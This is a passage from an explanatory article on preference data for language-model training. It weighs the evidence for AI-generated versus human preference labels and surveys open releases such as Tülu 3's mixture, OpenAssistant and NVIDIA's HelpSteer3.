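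The result is weaker evidence for AI labels than it seems. The small model had learned from the same workers' choices, so its labels reflected their typical preferences with some of the mistakes removed. Part of the gain may also come from dropping close pairs, regardless of who labelled them. In the main experiments, the "human" model trained on human labels for only the remaining 70% of the data. The researchers counted how often another reward model, rather than a person, scored a trained model's reply above the reply from before preference training, and they ran each experiment once.

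Djuhera and colleagues compared label quality more directly by having a separate reward model score the replies in each dataset. It agreed with the label on only 70–80% of pairs in UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and the two general-purpose mixtures, so GPT-4's labels and those from human ratings matched its scores about equally well. The comparison is rough because the reward model was itself trained on a mixture of preference datasets. The HelpSteer pairs also came from averaging the annotators' scores, and if the average included verbosity, a longer reply could win for its length alone.

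The evidence supports using AI labels to make a chat model score well, particularly when the alternative is a small or noisy human dataset. There is much less evidence on whether AI labels capture what people want, because most of these comparisons use an AI judge or an old set of human labels as the standard.

### Open models without open human data

The shift also explains why the preference data released in full with a few open models is labelled mostly by AI. Tülu 3, for example, came with the TuluDPO mixture, in which a language model had judged most of the replies. In 2026, Lambert knew of no equivalent release of human-labelled data.

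OpenAssistant came closest, back in 2023. It published its models, its conversations and its rules for volunteers, though not their individual rankings.

NVIDIA has published the comparisons behind its HelpSteer3 reward models, the written reasons for them and a detailed account of the annotators' instructions. But it built those models on Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta had already trained on its own unreleased preference data. Anyone trying to trace the finished models' behaviour back to people's choices would therefore have only NVIDIA's share of the data.
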